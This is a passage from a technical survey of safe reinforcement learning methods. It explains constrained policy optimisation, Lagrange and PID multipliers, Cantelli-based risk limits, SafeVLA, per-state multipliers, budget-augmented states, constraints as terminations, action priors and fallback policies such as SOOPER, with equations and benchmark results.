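With $w = 0.05$, an update can use 5% of the remaining margin without a penalty. If the limit is 25 and the current cost is 15, the update can raise the cost by 0.5 before the penalty applies. At a cost of 24, it can raise the cost by only 0.05. At a cost of 27, the margin is −2, so the penalty applies until the update has lowered the cost by 2. Unlike C-TRPO, C3PO needs no separate recovery phase.

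On the same eight tasks, C3PO's final policies had average costs below the limit of 25 in all but PointGoal (37.9) and CarButton (53.4). C3PO had the highest return of any method in PointPush (4.5, against 1.0 for C-TRPO), but a lower return than C-TRPO in HalfCheetah (2,458 against 2,841). Staying inside the safe region for most of training therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the final return, although a linear penalty evidently doesn't always keep the policy there.

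### Limiting the share of unsafe rollouts

A method that always meets its limit on average cost can still permit unsafe rollouts. If three rollouts in four have zero cost and the fourth has a cost of 100, the average is 25, so the policy satisfies a limit of 25 in every round of training with zero regret.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability that a rollout's total cost $C$ exceeds a limit $\ell$:

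$$\Pr(C > \ell) \le \varepsilon$$

CPO can handle this condition if each rollout has a cost of 1 when its total exceeds $\ell$ and 0 otherwise. But few rollouts exceed $\ell$ when the policy is nearly safe enough. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, only about 20 in 1,000 provide any information about how to avoid exceeding it, so the estimates are noisy.

Tangri and Calliess's method, Canary, uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the total cost, which it can estimate from all the rollouts. Cantelli's inequality states that for any distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and any $t > 0$,

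$$\Pr(C - \mu \ge t) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2}$$

Setting $t = \ell - \mu$ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives the constraint

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\right)\sigma^2 \le (\ell - \mu)^2$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the factor on the left is 49, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. With a limit of 100, a policy with a mean cost of 65 passes if its standard deviation is 5 but not if it is 6. The policy that has a cost of 0 three times out of four and 100 otherwise has a standard deviation of 43 and fails by a wide margin.

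To fit the variance into CPO's update, Canary has to write the square of the total cost as a sum over steps. Without discounting, a step with cost $c_t$ adds $c_t^2 + 2y_t c_t$, where $y_t$ is the rollout's total cost before that step. If each bump into the furniture has a cost of 1, a robot's first bump adds 1, its second adds 3 and its third adds 5, for a total of 9, the square of 3. The same damage therefore adds more in a rollout that has already gone badly. The policy also receives $y_t$ as an input, so it can learn to be more careful after an early mistake.

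If no update satisfies the constraint, Canary first brings the mean cost below the limit, then reduces the violation of the Cantelli constraint, and then resumes improving reward.

The experiments compared Canary with CPO, CVaR-CPO (a variant of CPO that limits the average cost of the worst 2% of rollouts) and an unconstrained learner. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot walks on a limited battery. In PointGoal, an agent has to get past hazards, and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. All the constrained methods had a target of 2%. The table gives the percentage of rollouts over the cost limit in the second half of training, with the return in brackets, averaged over 30 runs.

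| Task | Unconstrained | CPO | CVaR-CPO | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 69.4% (1,321) | 3.0% (203) | 3.8% (123) | 0.2% (81) |
| PointGoal | 51.2% (69.0) | 6.0% (12.1) | 1.5% (6.4) | 1.1% (4.0) |
| IcyLake | 30.8% (1.00) | 4.1% (0.96) | 2.0% (0.93) | 1.6% (0.67) |

CPO missed the target in all three tasks, even though its cost signal matched the condition exactly. Canary met the target on average in all three, and in 82 of its 90 individual runs. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, it did so without ever satisfying the stricter Cantelli constraint. The limit in EcoAnt was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean, short of the seven that constraint requires, yet only 0.2% of rollouts exceeded the limit.

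Some of this caution is necessary, because costs exceeded a limit 6.1 standard deviations from the mean about two million times more often than a normal distribution predicts. But Cantelli's inequality holds for every possible distribution, so using it also rules out many policies that meet the 2% target. In every task, Canary had the lowest return of the constrained methods in the table. In PointGoal, CVaR-CPO met the target in just as many runs (87%) and had a higher return.

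Canary's advantage also depends on costs arising in most rollouts, as battery use does. If the only cost is a rare fall, most rollouts have a total cost of zero, and the variance is about as hard to estimate as the probability of falling. Canary has a version of CPO's worst-case bound, again with $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator, where $\gamma$ is now the discount on costs. The bound goes to infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and the experiments didn't discount costs, which means $\gamma = 1$.

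## Lagrange multipliers and constraints at every state

CPO calculates a new weight on cost at every update, from estimates that can be wrong. A simpler approach keeps one weight for the whole of training and adjusts it by results: up after a round in which the policy exceeded its budget, down after a round in which it stayed below. This weight is a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$. With $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected cost, the agent maximises

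$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

and after each round the multiplier changes to

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. In optimisation theory the policy's parameters are the primal variables and the multiplier is a dual variable, so this is primal-dual learning. It needs no second derivatives and works with almost any learning algorithm.

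In the crossing, the penalised value of the bridge is $0.9 - 0.1\lambda$ and that of the detour is $0.882 - 0.02\lambda$, leaving out the term $\lambda d$, which is the same for every choice. The bridge is better when $\lambda$ is below 0.225, and the detour is better above that. At exactly 0.225 both are worth 0.8775, and so is any mixture of them. With a budget of 0.05, the best mixture is the one found earlier, which takes the bridge 37.5% of the time. A veto at 0.05 allows only the detour. The mixture's return of 0.889 is 0.007 higher than the detour's, but the mixture leads to two and a half times as many falls.

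The multiplier also measures how much the best return would rise per unit of extra budget. Raising the budget by 0.01 would raise the best return by 0.01 × 0.225 = 0.00225. If the budget is below 0.02, the agent can't even take the detour every time, and the multiplier jumps to 44.1. If the multiplier climbs past 44.1, waiting becomes the best choice.

At the right weight, 0.225, every mixture of bridge and detour is equally good, so finding that weight doesn't determine the policy. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, the multiplier starts at zero and the agent switches completely to the better choice each round. It takes the bridge for five rounds, while the multiplier climbs to 0.25. Then it takes the detour, the multiplier drops to 0.22, and it goes back to the bridge. From then on it repeats an eight-round cycle, with three rounds on the bridge and five on the detour. Averaged over the cycle, its choices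 are exactly the best mixture, but the policy is at twice its budget in every bridge round.

### Why the multiplier lags, and how to damp it

A neural network changes more gradually than this, which causes a different problem. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. It peaks when the cost reaches the limit. By then it is too high, so the cost drops well below the limit, and the multiplier has to fall before the agent can resume improving its reward. It often falls too far, and the cost rises above the limit again.

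Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar fault in control engineering. A controller that responds only to the accumulated error, called an integral controller, tends to lag a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls. Engineers usually add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. Together they make a PID controller. For the multiplier, the rule becomes

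$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D \max(0,\, J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1}))\big)$$

Here $\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the current violation and $I_k$ is the running total of violations, which can't go below zero. The table shows how the multiplier would respond to four rounds of falling costs with a limit of 25, $K_I = 0.01$ and no derivative term.

| Cost | Violation | Multiplier, integral only | Multiplier with $K_P = 0.02$ |
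|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 35 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 15 | −10 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

With the proportional term, the multiplier is highest when the violation is worst and is already falling by the time the cost comes back down to the limit. The derivative term can raise the multiplier while the cost is still under the limit. For example, with $K_D = 0.1$, a rise in cost from 15 to 23 in one round adds 0.8 to the multiplier. The derivative term subtracts nothing when the cost falls, so it never speeds up a return to the limit.

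The damping also shows up in the mathematics. For a policy with one parameter $x$, an objective $f(x)$ to minimise and a constraint $g(x) = 0$, continuous updates follow

$$\ddot{x} + \big(f'' + \lambda g'' + \beta (g')^2\big)\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g\, g' = 0$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, where the term in brackets is the friction. The proportional term, with strength $\beta$, adds $\beta (g')^2$, which is never negative, so it can increase the friction but never reduce it.

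Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The ordinary multiplier oscillated or overshot in most of them. In a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, the proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested. At a limit of 200, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit. A larger $K_I$ also reduced the oscillations, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the return. In four tasks, the proportional term reduced the total violation over training for all but the largest values of $K_I$.

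Rewards on a different scale need a different multiplier, so Stooke and colleagues also tried rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Learning then went almost identically when they multiplied all rewards by 10 or by 0.1. None of this guarantees that every policy during training will stay within the limit. Convergence proofs for the ordinary multiplier method usually assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

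### Multipliers against CPO

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym and used it to compare CPO with multiplier methods. Its 18 constrained tasks combine three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged walker) with three jobs (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) at two densities of hazards. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe path. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks and three runs of each, as percentages of unconstrained PPO's result.

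| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TRPO | 109.4 | 113.2 | 100.4 |
| PPO with multiplier | 24.0 | 2.6 | 24.5 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 33.1 | 1.8 | 26.5 |
| CPO | 78.4 | 59.3 | 64.6 |

CPO broke the limit in almost every task, while the multiplier methods roughly kept to it. This contradicted the original CPO experiments, though Achiam co-wrote both papers. Ray and colleagues attribute the result to approximation errors in CPO, which these harder tasks probably made worse. An accumulating multiplier has an advantage here because the weight on cost keeps growing for as long as the cost is too high, even if a bad gradient estimate is the cause. CPO recalculates from scratch at each update, so it can repeat the same mistake.

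The comparison has weaknesses. Ray and colleagues tuned each method by hand, warn that perhaps none was performing at its best, and left out the failure predictor that had given the original CPO a safety margin. The multiplier methods lost much of their return in keeping costs low. With the four-legged robot, their policies were nearly within the cost limit, but PPO with a multiplier earned 0% of the unconstrained return and TRPO with a multiplier about 5%. Without a constraint, the robot learned to walk and reach goals.

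Later results mostly favour multipliers too, though less strongly. FOCOPS, which also adjusts its cost weight a little after each round, earned more reward than CPO in the tests described earlier. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, rated the PID version one of the two most successful safe learning methods of the time. However, Dawood's action-scaling regulator had far fewer violations than the PID version on a two-legged robot.

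### SafeVLA

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's actions. Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) further trained one such model, SPOC, in simulated homes, with a reward for completing the task and a multiplier on safety costs. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both in sequence. For the simulations, 150,000 generated homes and 800,000 objects were available.

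The costs come from five checks that the programmers wrote by hand:

- *Corners:* the robot collides in a confined space, which the check detects by counting the reachable and unreachable points nearby.
- *Blind spots:* it hits something that it saw earlier but can't see now.
- *Fragile collections:* it damages or displaces fragile things next to its target.
- *Critical points:* it makes a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
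- *Dangerous equipment:* it touches something like a lit stove.

Each violation has a cost of 1. If a check covers several steps, as with blind spots, the whole cost is assigned to the last one, so the learning algorithm has to attribute it to the earlier action that caused the violation. Zhang and colleagues gave hitting a door the same cost as knocking a knife off a table because severity depends on the setting, and they note that the method could also use weighted costs.

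The training problem with several constraints is

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[-J(\pi_\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_i J_{C_i}(\pi_\theta)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The implementation adds the five costs together and uses a single multiplier, which starts at 0.001 and changes by 0.035 times the violation after each round. The policy follows PPO's loss for reward minus $\lambda$ times a matching term for cost, all divided by $1 + \lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't cause huge steps. The cost limit is 20% of the cost of FLaRe, an earlier method that fine-tunes the same kind of model for task success alone. For finding objects, this gives a limit of about 2.3 violations per attempt.

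The table shows success rates in the simulator, with average violations per attempt in brackets. The fixed-penalty method is FLaRe with the safety costs subtracted from the reward.

| Task | SPOC | FLaRe | Fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 43.0% (13.5) | 82.2% (12.4) | 75.0% (4.8) | 86.5% (1.9) |
| Pick it up | 86.0% (10.3) | 91.2% (7.1) | 91.8% (7.5) | 92.8% (0.4) |
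| Find and pick up | 14.0% (14.0) | 60.5% (43.4) | 45.0% (18.2) | 63.7% (8.1) |

The 83.58% reduction relative to FLaRe is the fall in violations summed over the three tasks, so it mostly reflects the combined task. Success was about 3 percentage points higher on average. This is a much better trade-off than in Safety Gym, possibly because the model could already do part of the tasks before it was constrained. But a limit set relative to a robot that commits many violations can still be loose. SafeVLA averaged eight violations per attempt in the combined task, which is too many for use in a home.

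The multiplier did better than any fixed penalty that met the same limit. The cost usually dropped below the limit within the first million of 15 million training steps and stayed there, so a PID version had little oscillation to damp. That version had slightly fewer violations when finding objects (1.6) but more when picking them up (2.3). The training scenes also mattered. When trained in one-room scenes without the five kinds of hazard, the same method produced a model with 5.0 violations per attempt and a 64.5% success rate at finding objects.

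Zhang and colleagues then tested SafeVLA under harder conditions. When they changed the colours, lighting or materials, its violations when finding objects rose to between 2.5 and 3.2, above the training limit in every case but well below FLaRe's 12.4 under normal conditions. When they reordered the words of the instruction, success fell to 19.5% and violations fell to 1.3. On tasks that were practically impossible, FLaRe averaged 71.7 violations and SafeVLA 2.2, often because SafeVLA looked around for a while and then largely stopped moving. Stopping was sensible on those tasks, but the cost signal is just as low when a robot stops in the middle of a task it could finish.

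Two of the paper's claims about generalisation are weaker than they look. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on five new kinds of violation proposed by the language model GPT-4, and SafeVLA averaged 0.5 violations per attempt, compared with 11.1 for FLaRe. However, the original five checks already caught more than 95% of these violations, so the test included little that was new. The paper also concludes that safety no longer depends on whether the task succeeds, because the correlation between cost and success (−0.18, p = 0.014) was not significant at the 1% level. That is poor evidence that the two are unrelated.

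Zhang and colleagues also ran the pick-up policy on a physical two-armed robot, where it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no failure rate. *VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of training treats safety as a soft goal and enforces no boundary while the robot is running. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the constrained training but adds a video model that predicts future safety costs. *ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces the constant trade-off between reward and cost with a safety critic that determines whether the robot is in a feasible region, where the policy trains for reward, or near an unsafe state, where it trains to recover. Across five benchmarks, this cut the safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13.

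### A multiplier for each starting state

A single multiplier can't tell who bears the risk. The robot that falls far more often on wet floors than on dry ones still meets its average budget of 0.05, so its multiplier has no reason to rise. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, replace the single number with a neural network that outputs a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each starting state. The agent maximises

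$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_0}\big[V(s) - \lambda(s)\,(V_C(s) - d)\big]$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $V_C(s)$ is the expected cost of a run that begins in $s$. On wet floors the multiplier rises until the robot's risk there is down to 0.05. On dry floors it stays at zero.

The size of the multiplier also indicates whether a state is feasible. A value of zero means the constraint doesn't restrict the policy in that state, and a positive, stable value means the policy is at its limit. If no policy can meet the limit, the violation persists and the multiplier grows without bound. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it starts 8 metres from an obstacle, a collision is certain and the multiplier goes to infinity. In practice, Ma and colleagues treat any value above a chosen threshold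 as infinite. The network therefore gives a rough estimate of which states are feasible, without a model of the car.

Ma and colleagues report fewer violations and higher average reward than earlier methods on several tasks. They also derive, under convexity assumptions they admit may be a little strong, that the best reward with a limit for each state is at least as high as with a limit on the average. But when every starting state is feasible, it can't be higher, because any policy that meets the limit in each state also meets it on average. The higher rewards in those cases must therefore come from better learning.

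The limit still applies to an average over everything that happens after the start, so one run in twenty from a given wet floor can end in a fall.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

Suppose a robot may spend at most 10 seconds in a hazardous area. Halfway through its task, it can take a shortcut that needs 7 more seconds there or a longer route that needs 2. If it has used 2 seconds so far, either route keeps it within the limit and it can take the shortcut, but if it has used 7, only the longer route does. A policy that receives just the robot's position gets the same input in both cases, so it can't choose correctly between them. For this reason, Canary's policy also receives the total cost so far.

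Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state. It starts at $d$, and each step updates it by

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}$$

Without a discount, the robot reaches the halfway point with $z = 8$ or $z = 3$ and can choose its actions based on that value. Dividing by the cost discount $\gamma_c$ makes up for the lower weight of later costs. The original constraint becomes a condition on the final value of $z$, which designers can require to be non-negative on average or in every run.

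Requiring $z$ to stay nonnegative in every run is strict. In the crossing, a fall costs 1 and the budget is 0.05, so any fall makes $z$ negative and the agent has to wait. The condition suits costs that build up in small amounts, such as wear or time near a hazard, better than it suits a single disaster.

Once the budget is an input, the trainer can change it during training. Sootla and colleagues' method, Simmer, starts with a strict budget and relaxes it towards the target, because they had observed smaller bursts of cost with lower budgets. One version sets the next budget with a controller much like the one for the multiplier, and another learns when to raise or lower it. Both tighten the budget again if costs run too high. In the experiments, the schedule could reduce violations during training, although Sootla and colleagues think a learner without a model of its environment will almost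 certainly commit some.

Simmer assumes that the agent can solve the task at every budget on the schedule. At a budget of 0.01, the best policy in the crossing takes the detour half the time and waits otherwise. At a budget of zero, the best policy only waits, so the agent gathers no experience of crossing to use when the budget rises.

### Violations that cut off future reward

A robot with a budget for total contact force could hit an object too hard on impact and make up for it by being gentle afterwards. In *constraints as terminations*, a method first used for walking robots, each violation instead reduces all the reward that follows:

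$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\prod_{t'=0}^{t} \gamma\,(1-\delta_{t'})\Big)\, r_t\Big], \qquad \delta = \max_i\; p_i \min\!\Big(1,\, \frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}}\Big)$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest violation of that limit in each batch of data, and $p_i$ is the largest penalty for exceeding it. With $\delta = 0.5$, one violation halves the value of all reward from that step on. This has the same effect on expected reward as ending the episode with probability 0.5, but the run can continue and the agent can learn to recover. The formula takes the maximum over the limits, so it doesn't sum the penalties for simultaneous violations.

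The agent still weighs the reward it would lose by breaking a constraint against what it would gain. In the crossing, it would keep taking the bridge if only a fall triggered the penalty, because a fall already ends the episode without reward. The constraint has to respond to the danger before the fall. If it penalised stepping onto the bridge, any $\delta$ above 0.02 would make the detour better. The method also depends on the agent having reward to lose, because an agent that loses a point at every step would gain by breaking a rule.

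*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to train a simulated spacecraft to catch space debris. It approaches a tumbling cube of unknown mass, presses a disc against each of two opposite faces and stops the cube's rotation. The spacecraft must keep the contact force below 20 newtons and hold its own body almost still while gripping.

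Scaling by $c_i^{\max}$ weakened the penalty during the grip, when drift is most harmful. The spacecraft approaches at about 0.1 metres per second, but its body should move no faster than 0.01 while it grips. If a single limit of 0.01 applies throughout, the approach violates it by 0.09 in every batch, so $c_i^{\max}$ is 0.09. A drift of 0.01 above the limit during the grip then counts as only 0.01/0.09 = 0.11 of the maximum. With $p = 0.25$, the penalty $\delta$ is about 0.03, which is too small to matter.

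Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues split the constraint in two. A loose limit of 0.08 always applies, and a tight limit of 0.01 applies only during contact and has its own scale. The same drift now has a penalty of about 0.5. Part of the increase comes from raising $p$ to 0.5, but most comes from the separate scale. To check this, they trained another policy with one constraint and one scale, switching the limit from loose to tight on contact. Its success rate was 23.8%, against 99.5% for the full method in 1,000 simulated trials. It still reached the cube and gripped it every time, but it couldn't bring everything to rest.

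In those 1,000 trials, the cube never hit the body of the spacecraft, and the contact force was too high in 0.27% of steps. In the five failures, the spacecraft kept its grip, but the cube was still turning slightly too fast at some point in the final second. The method has no worst-case guarantee, and nobody has yet tried it on hardware. When the cubes tumbled up to 2.6 times as fast as in training, success dropped to 79.8%. There were still no collisions, which Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues take as evidence that the spacecraft remains safe even when it can't complete the task. But the spacecraft exceeded the tight limits on its own movement in 29% to 38% of steps, so their conclusion holds for collisions and contact force but not for every constraint.

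## Learned action priors and safe fallback policies

An action prior is a distribution over actions in each state, written $\pi_0(a \mid s)$, that usually comes from records of earlier behaviour. The learning objective pulls the agent's policy towards this prior, which influences what the agent tries from the first episode, whereas a Lagrange multiplier rises only after the agent has broken its safety limit. A complete policy learned earlier can also serve as a fallback that takes over before the agent exceeds that limit.

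### Weighting actions by a prior

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard objective, which subtracts a penalty for departing from the prior:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

This divergence also defines CPO's trust region, but here it measures the policy's distance from the prior. CPO sets a limit on the divergence, whereas the objective here penalises it with a weight $\beta$, called the temperature.

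For a single choice among actions with values $Q(a)$, the agent maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

over probabilities that add up to 1. With a multiplier $\eta$ for that condition, setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

$$Q(a) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \beta - \eta = 0$$

The last two terms are the same for every action, so they only contribute a common factor, which the condition on the sum determines:

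$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,\exp(Q(a)/\beta)}{\sum_{a'} \pi_0(a')\,\exp(Q(a')/\beta)}$$

In the crossing example, suppose earlier agents waited in 20% of runs, took the bridge in 10% and took the detour in 70%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are 0.2 for waiting, $0.1 \times e^{9} = 810$ for the bridge and $0.7 \times e^{8.82} = 4{,}738$ for the detour. The new policy therefore takes the bridge about 15% of the time and the detour about 85%.

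| Prior | Temperature | Wait | Bridge | Detour | Risk | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agents | before any reward | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.024 | 0.707 |
| Earlier agents | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.027 | 0.802 |
| Earlier agents | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.032 | 0.885 |
| Earlier agents | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.057 | 0.890 |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.064 | 0.892 |

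Before the agent has received any reward, its value estimates are all equal, so the exponentials cancel and the policy equals the prior, including its tendency to wait. This prior reaches the goal in about 78% of runs, so the agent soon learns that crossing leads to reward. With a prior that waited in 99 out of 100 runs, the agent would wait for about 100 runs, on average, before its first crossing.

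A uniform prior, which is equivalent to SAC's bonus for varied actions, gives a risk of 0.064 at the same temperature, so the prior learned from earlier agents halves the risk. However, the formula has no cost term. The policy avoids the bridge only because earlier agents did, and its risk rises from 0.024 to 0.032 as it learns about reward. At temperatures below about 0.0125, the risk exceeds a budget of 0.05.

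FOCOPS's update has the same form, but with the previous policy in place of the prior. If the agent used each new policy as the prior for the next update, eight updates at a temperature of 0.1 would have the same effect as one at 0.0125, and the risk would reach 0.05. A fixed prior, by contrast, keeps its influence as long as the temperature stays the same.

In a task with several steps, the action values have to include the penalties still to come. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) calculates them backwards from the last step, giving each state the value

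$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$$

Suppose that at the halfway point of the detour, the prior assigns probability 0.9 to the careful step (worth 0.98) and 0.1 to the jump (worth 0.5). With $\beta = 0.1$, the halfway point is worth 0.970, which is between the average value under the prior, 0.932, and the value of the best action, 0.98.

Hussing and colleagues choose the temperature according to how unreliable the value estimates are. If two sets of estimates differ by at most $\Delta$ in a state, a temperature of at least $\Delta/\kappa$ keeps the divergence between the two resulting policies to at most $2\kappa$. They use a uniform prior, but any shared prior cancels out of the comparison in the same way. Their algorithm estimates $\Delta$ from the disagreement between an agent's two critics. In 18 simulated control tasks, it cut the divergence between independently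 trained policies by up to two orders of magnitude. With a sensible prior, the same rule would keep the agent close to known behaviour wherever its value estimates are unreliable.

### What a prior cannot rule out

The penalty discourages unusual actions without forbidding them, so *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) describes the safety guarantees of this objective during training as limited. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the temperature is 0.1, the update can multiply an action's probability by as much as $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An action with a one-in-a-million probability under the prior could then reach a probability of about 2%.

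The prior sets a hard limit only when it gives an action a probability of exactly zero, because the penalty for choosing that action is then infinite. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) shows that learning with this penalty converges when the set of actions is finite, provided that the ratio of policy to prior is defined almost everywhere. A hard limit can also rule out good actions. If no earlier agent had taken the detour, a prior that exactly copied those agents' choices would exclude it permanently.

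Learned priors became popular in robotics around 2020, mainly to speed up learning. *Parrot* (Singh, Liu et al., 2020) trains a network on successful trials from many tasks to turn random noise $z$ into a plausible action for the current camera image. On a new task, the agent chooses $z$ and the network converts it into an action. At first the agent draws $z$ from a standard normal distribution, so its actions resemble those in the earlier trials.

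The conversion is invertible, so for any action there is a value of $z$ that produces it. Suppose the network sets the robot's forward speed near the stairs to $0.3 + 0.1z$ metres per second. Random values of $z$ then give speeds between 0.1 and 0.5 about 95% of the time, and a speed of 1 or more about once in a trillion samples. But if a policy has learned to output $z = 7$ there, the robot drives at 1 metre per second every time. Singh and colleagues wanted this freedom so that the agent could still try new behaviour.

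Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, put the prior on skills, which are action sequences of a fixed length. Their method, SPiRL, learns a decoder that turns a short code into a skill, and a prior over which codes suit the current state. The agent then learns a new task with the penalty above applied to its choice of code. One of the three simulated tests used 400 recordings of a person operating a robot arm in a kitchen, and the arm had to combine the skills in a new order. Agents with the same skills but no prior over them did not perform well in the tests.

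SPiRL restricts the agent to action sequences that the decoder produces, but this restriction is not a safety constraint. The agent also chooses a new skill only after finishing the last one, so a robot rolling at 1 metre per second with one-second skills covers a metre before it can choose to brake.

A prior trained only on safe recordings can still favour unsafe actions. Generative models are unreliable on inputs unlike their training data, and sometimes rate them as more likely than the training data itself. Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *SAFER*, checked Parrot's prior on held-out data from a grasping task and found that it gave unsafe actions high likelihood. Their remedy is to train on unsafe examples too, raising the likelihood of safe actions and lowering that of unsafe ones:

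$$\log p(a_{\text{safe}} \mid s, c) - \lambda \log p(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, c)$$

Here $c$ summarises recent observations, such as where people and animals were before they went out of view. In grasping tasks modelled on the board game Operation, the resulting prior led to more successes and fewer violations than earlier methods. Like a safety critic, the prior needs recorded failures.

### A guide that has not seen the task

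Engineers may know what is dangerous in a building long before they know what task a robot will do there. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão et al., 2023) therefore trains a "guide" policy in a controlled environment that supplies the costs but not the task's reward. The guide is instead rewarded for the distance it moves at each step, subject to a limit on cost. A guide trained only to vary its actions, without the distance reward, was safe but explored a much smaller area.

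A second policy, the student, then learns the real task with the guide as its action prior. The temperature sets the strength of the pull towards the guide and equals the Lagrange multiplier on the student's cost, so the pull is strong while the student exceeds its cost budget and fades as it becomes safe. The student starts every episode in control, but the guide takes over for the rest of the episode as soon as the student incurs any cost.

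Yang and colleagues ran three simulated navigation tasks ten times each. Their method and one other stayed within the cost limit throughout training, though the other had help from an expert already trained on the target task. CPO exceeded the limit, even when it started from a policy pre-trained for safety. Costs also exceeded the limit in the two harder tasks when a gradual shift from guide to student replaced the handover.

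The guide is guaranteed to stay safe only if the same behaviour has the same cost in both environments. The results also exclude any violations the guide committed during its own training. The handover happens only after the first cost, which in the crossing example is the fall.

### SOOPER's switch

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER (safe online optimism for pessimistic expansion in RL), an algorithm that hands over control earlier, based on a prediction. It starts with a cautious policy $\hat\pi$, called the prior policy, from a simulator or a fixed dataset. This policy may do the task badly, but it has to stay within the budget $d$.

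SOOPER also learns a model of the environment, an ensemble of neural networks whose disagreement about the next state, $\sigma_n(s,a)$ in episode $n$, measures the model's uncertainty. From the model, SOOPER estimates the cost of taking action $a$ once and following the prior policy from then on:

$$Q_c^{\hat\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + w\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a\Big]$$

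The term with weight $w$ adds to the estimated cost wherever the model is uncertain, which makes the estimate pessimistic. SOOPER's estimate is for a fixed prior policy, whereas SQRL's critic estimates the risk of a policy that is still changing. In SOOPER, an action therefore looks dangerous only if the prior policy could not recover from it at low cost.

Before each action, SOOPER adds this estimate to the cost already incurred in the episode:

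$$\Phi_t = \sum_{\tau < t} \gamma^\tau c(s_\tau, a_\tau) + \gamma^t Q_c^{\hat\pi}(s_t, a_t)$$

If $\Phi_t$ is below $d$, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the prior policy takes over until the episode ends, whereas Recovery RL returns control as soon as the task policy proposes an acceptable action.

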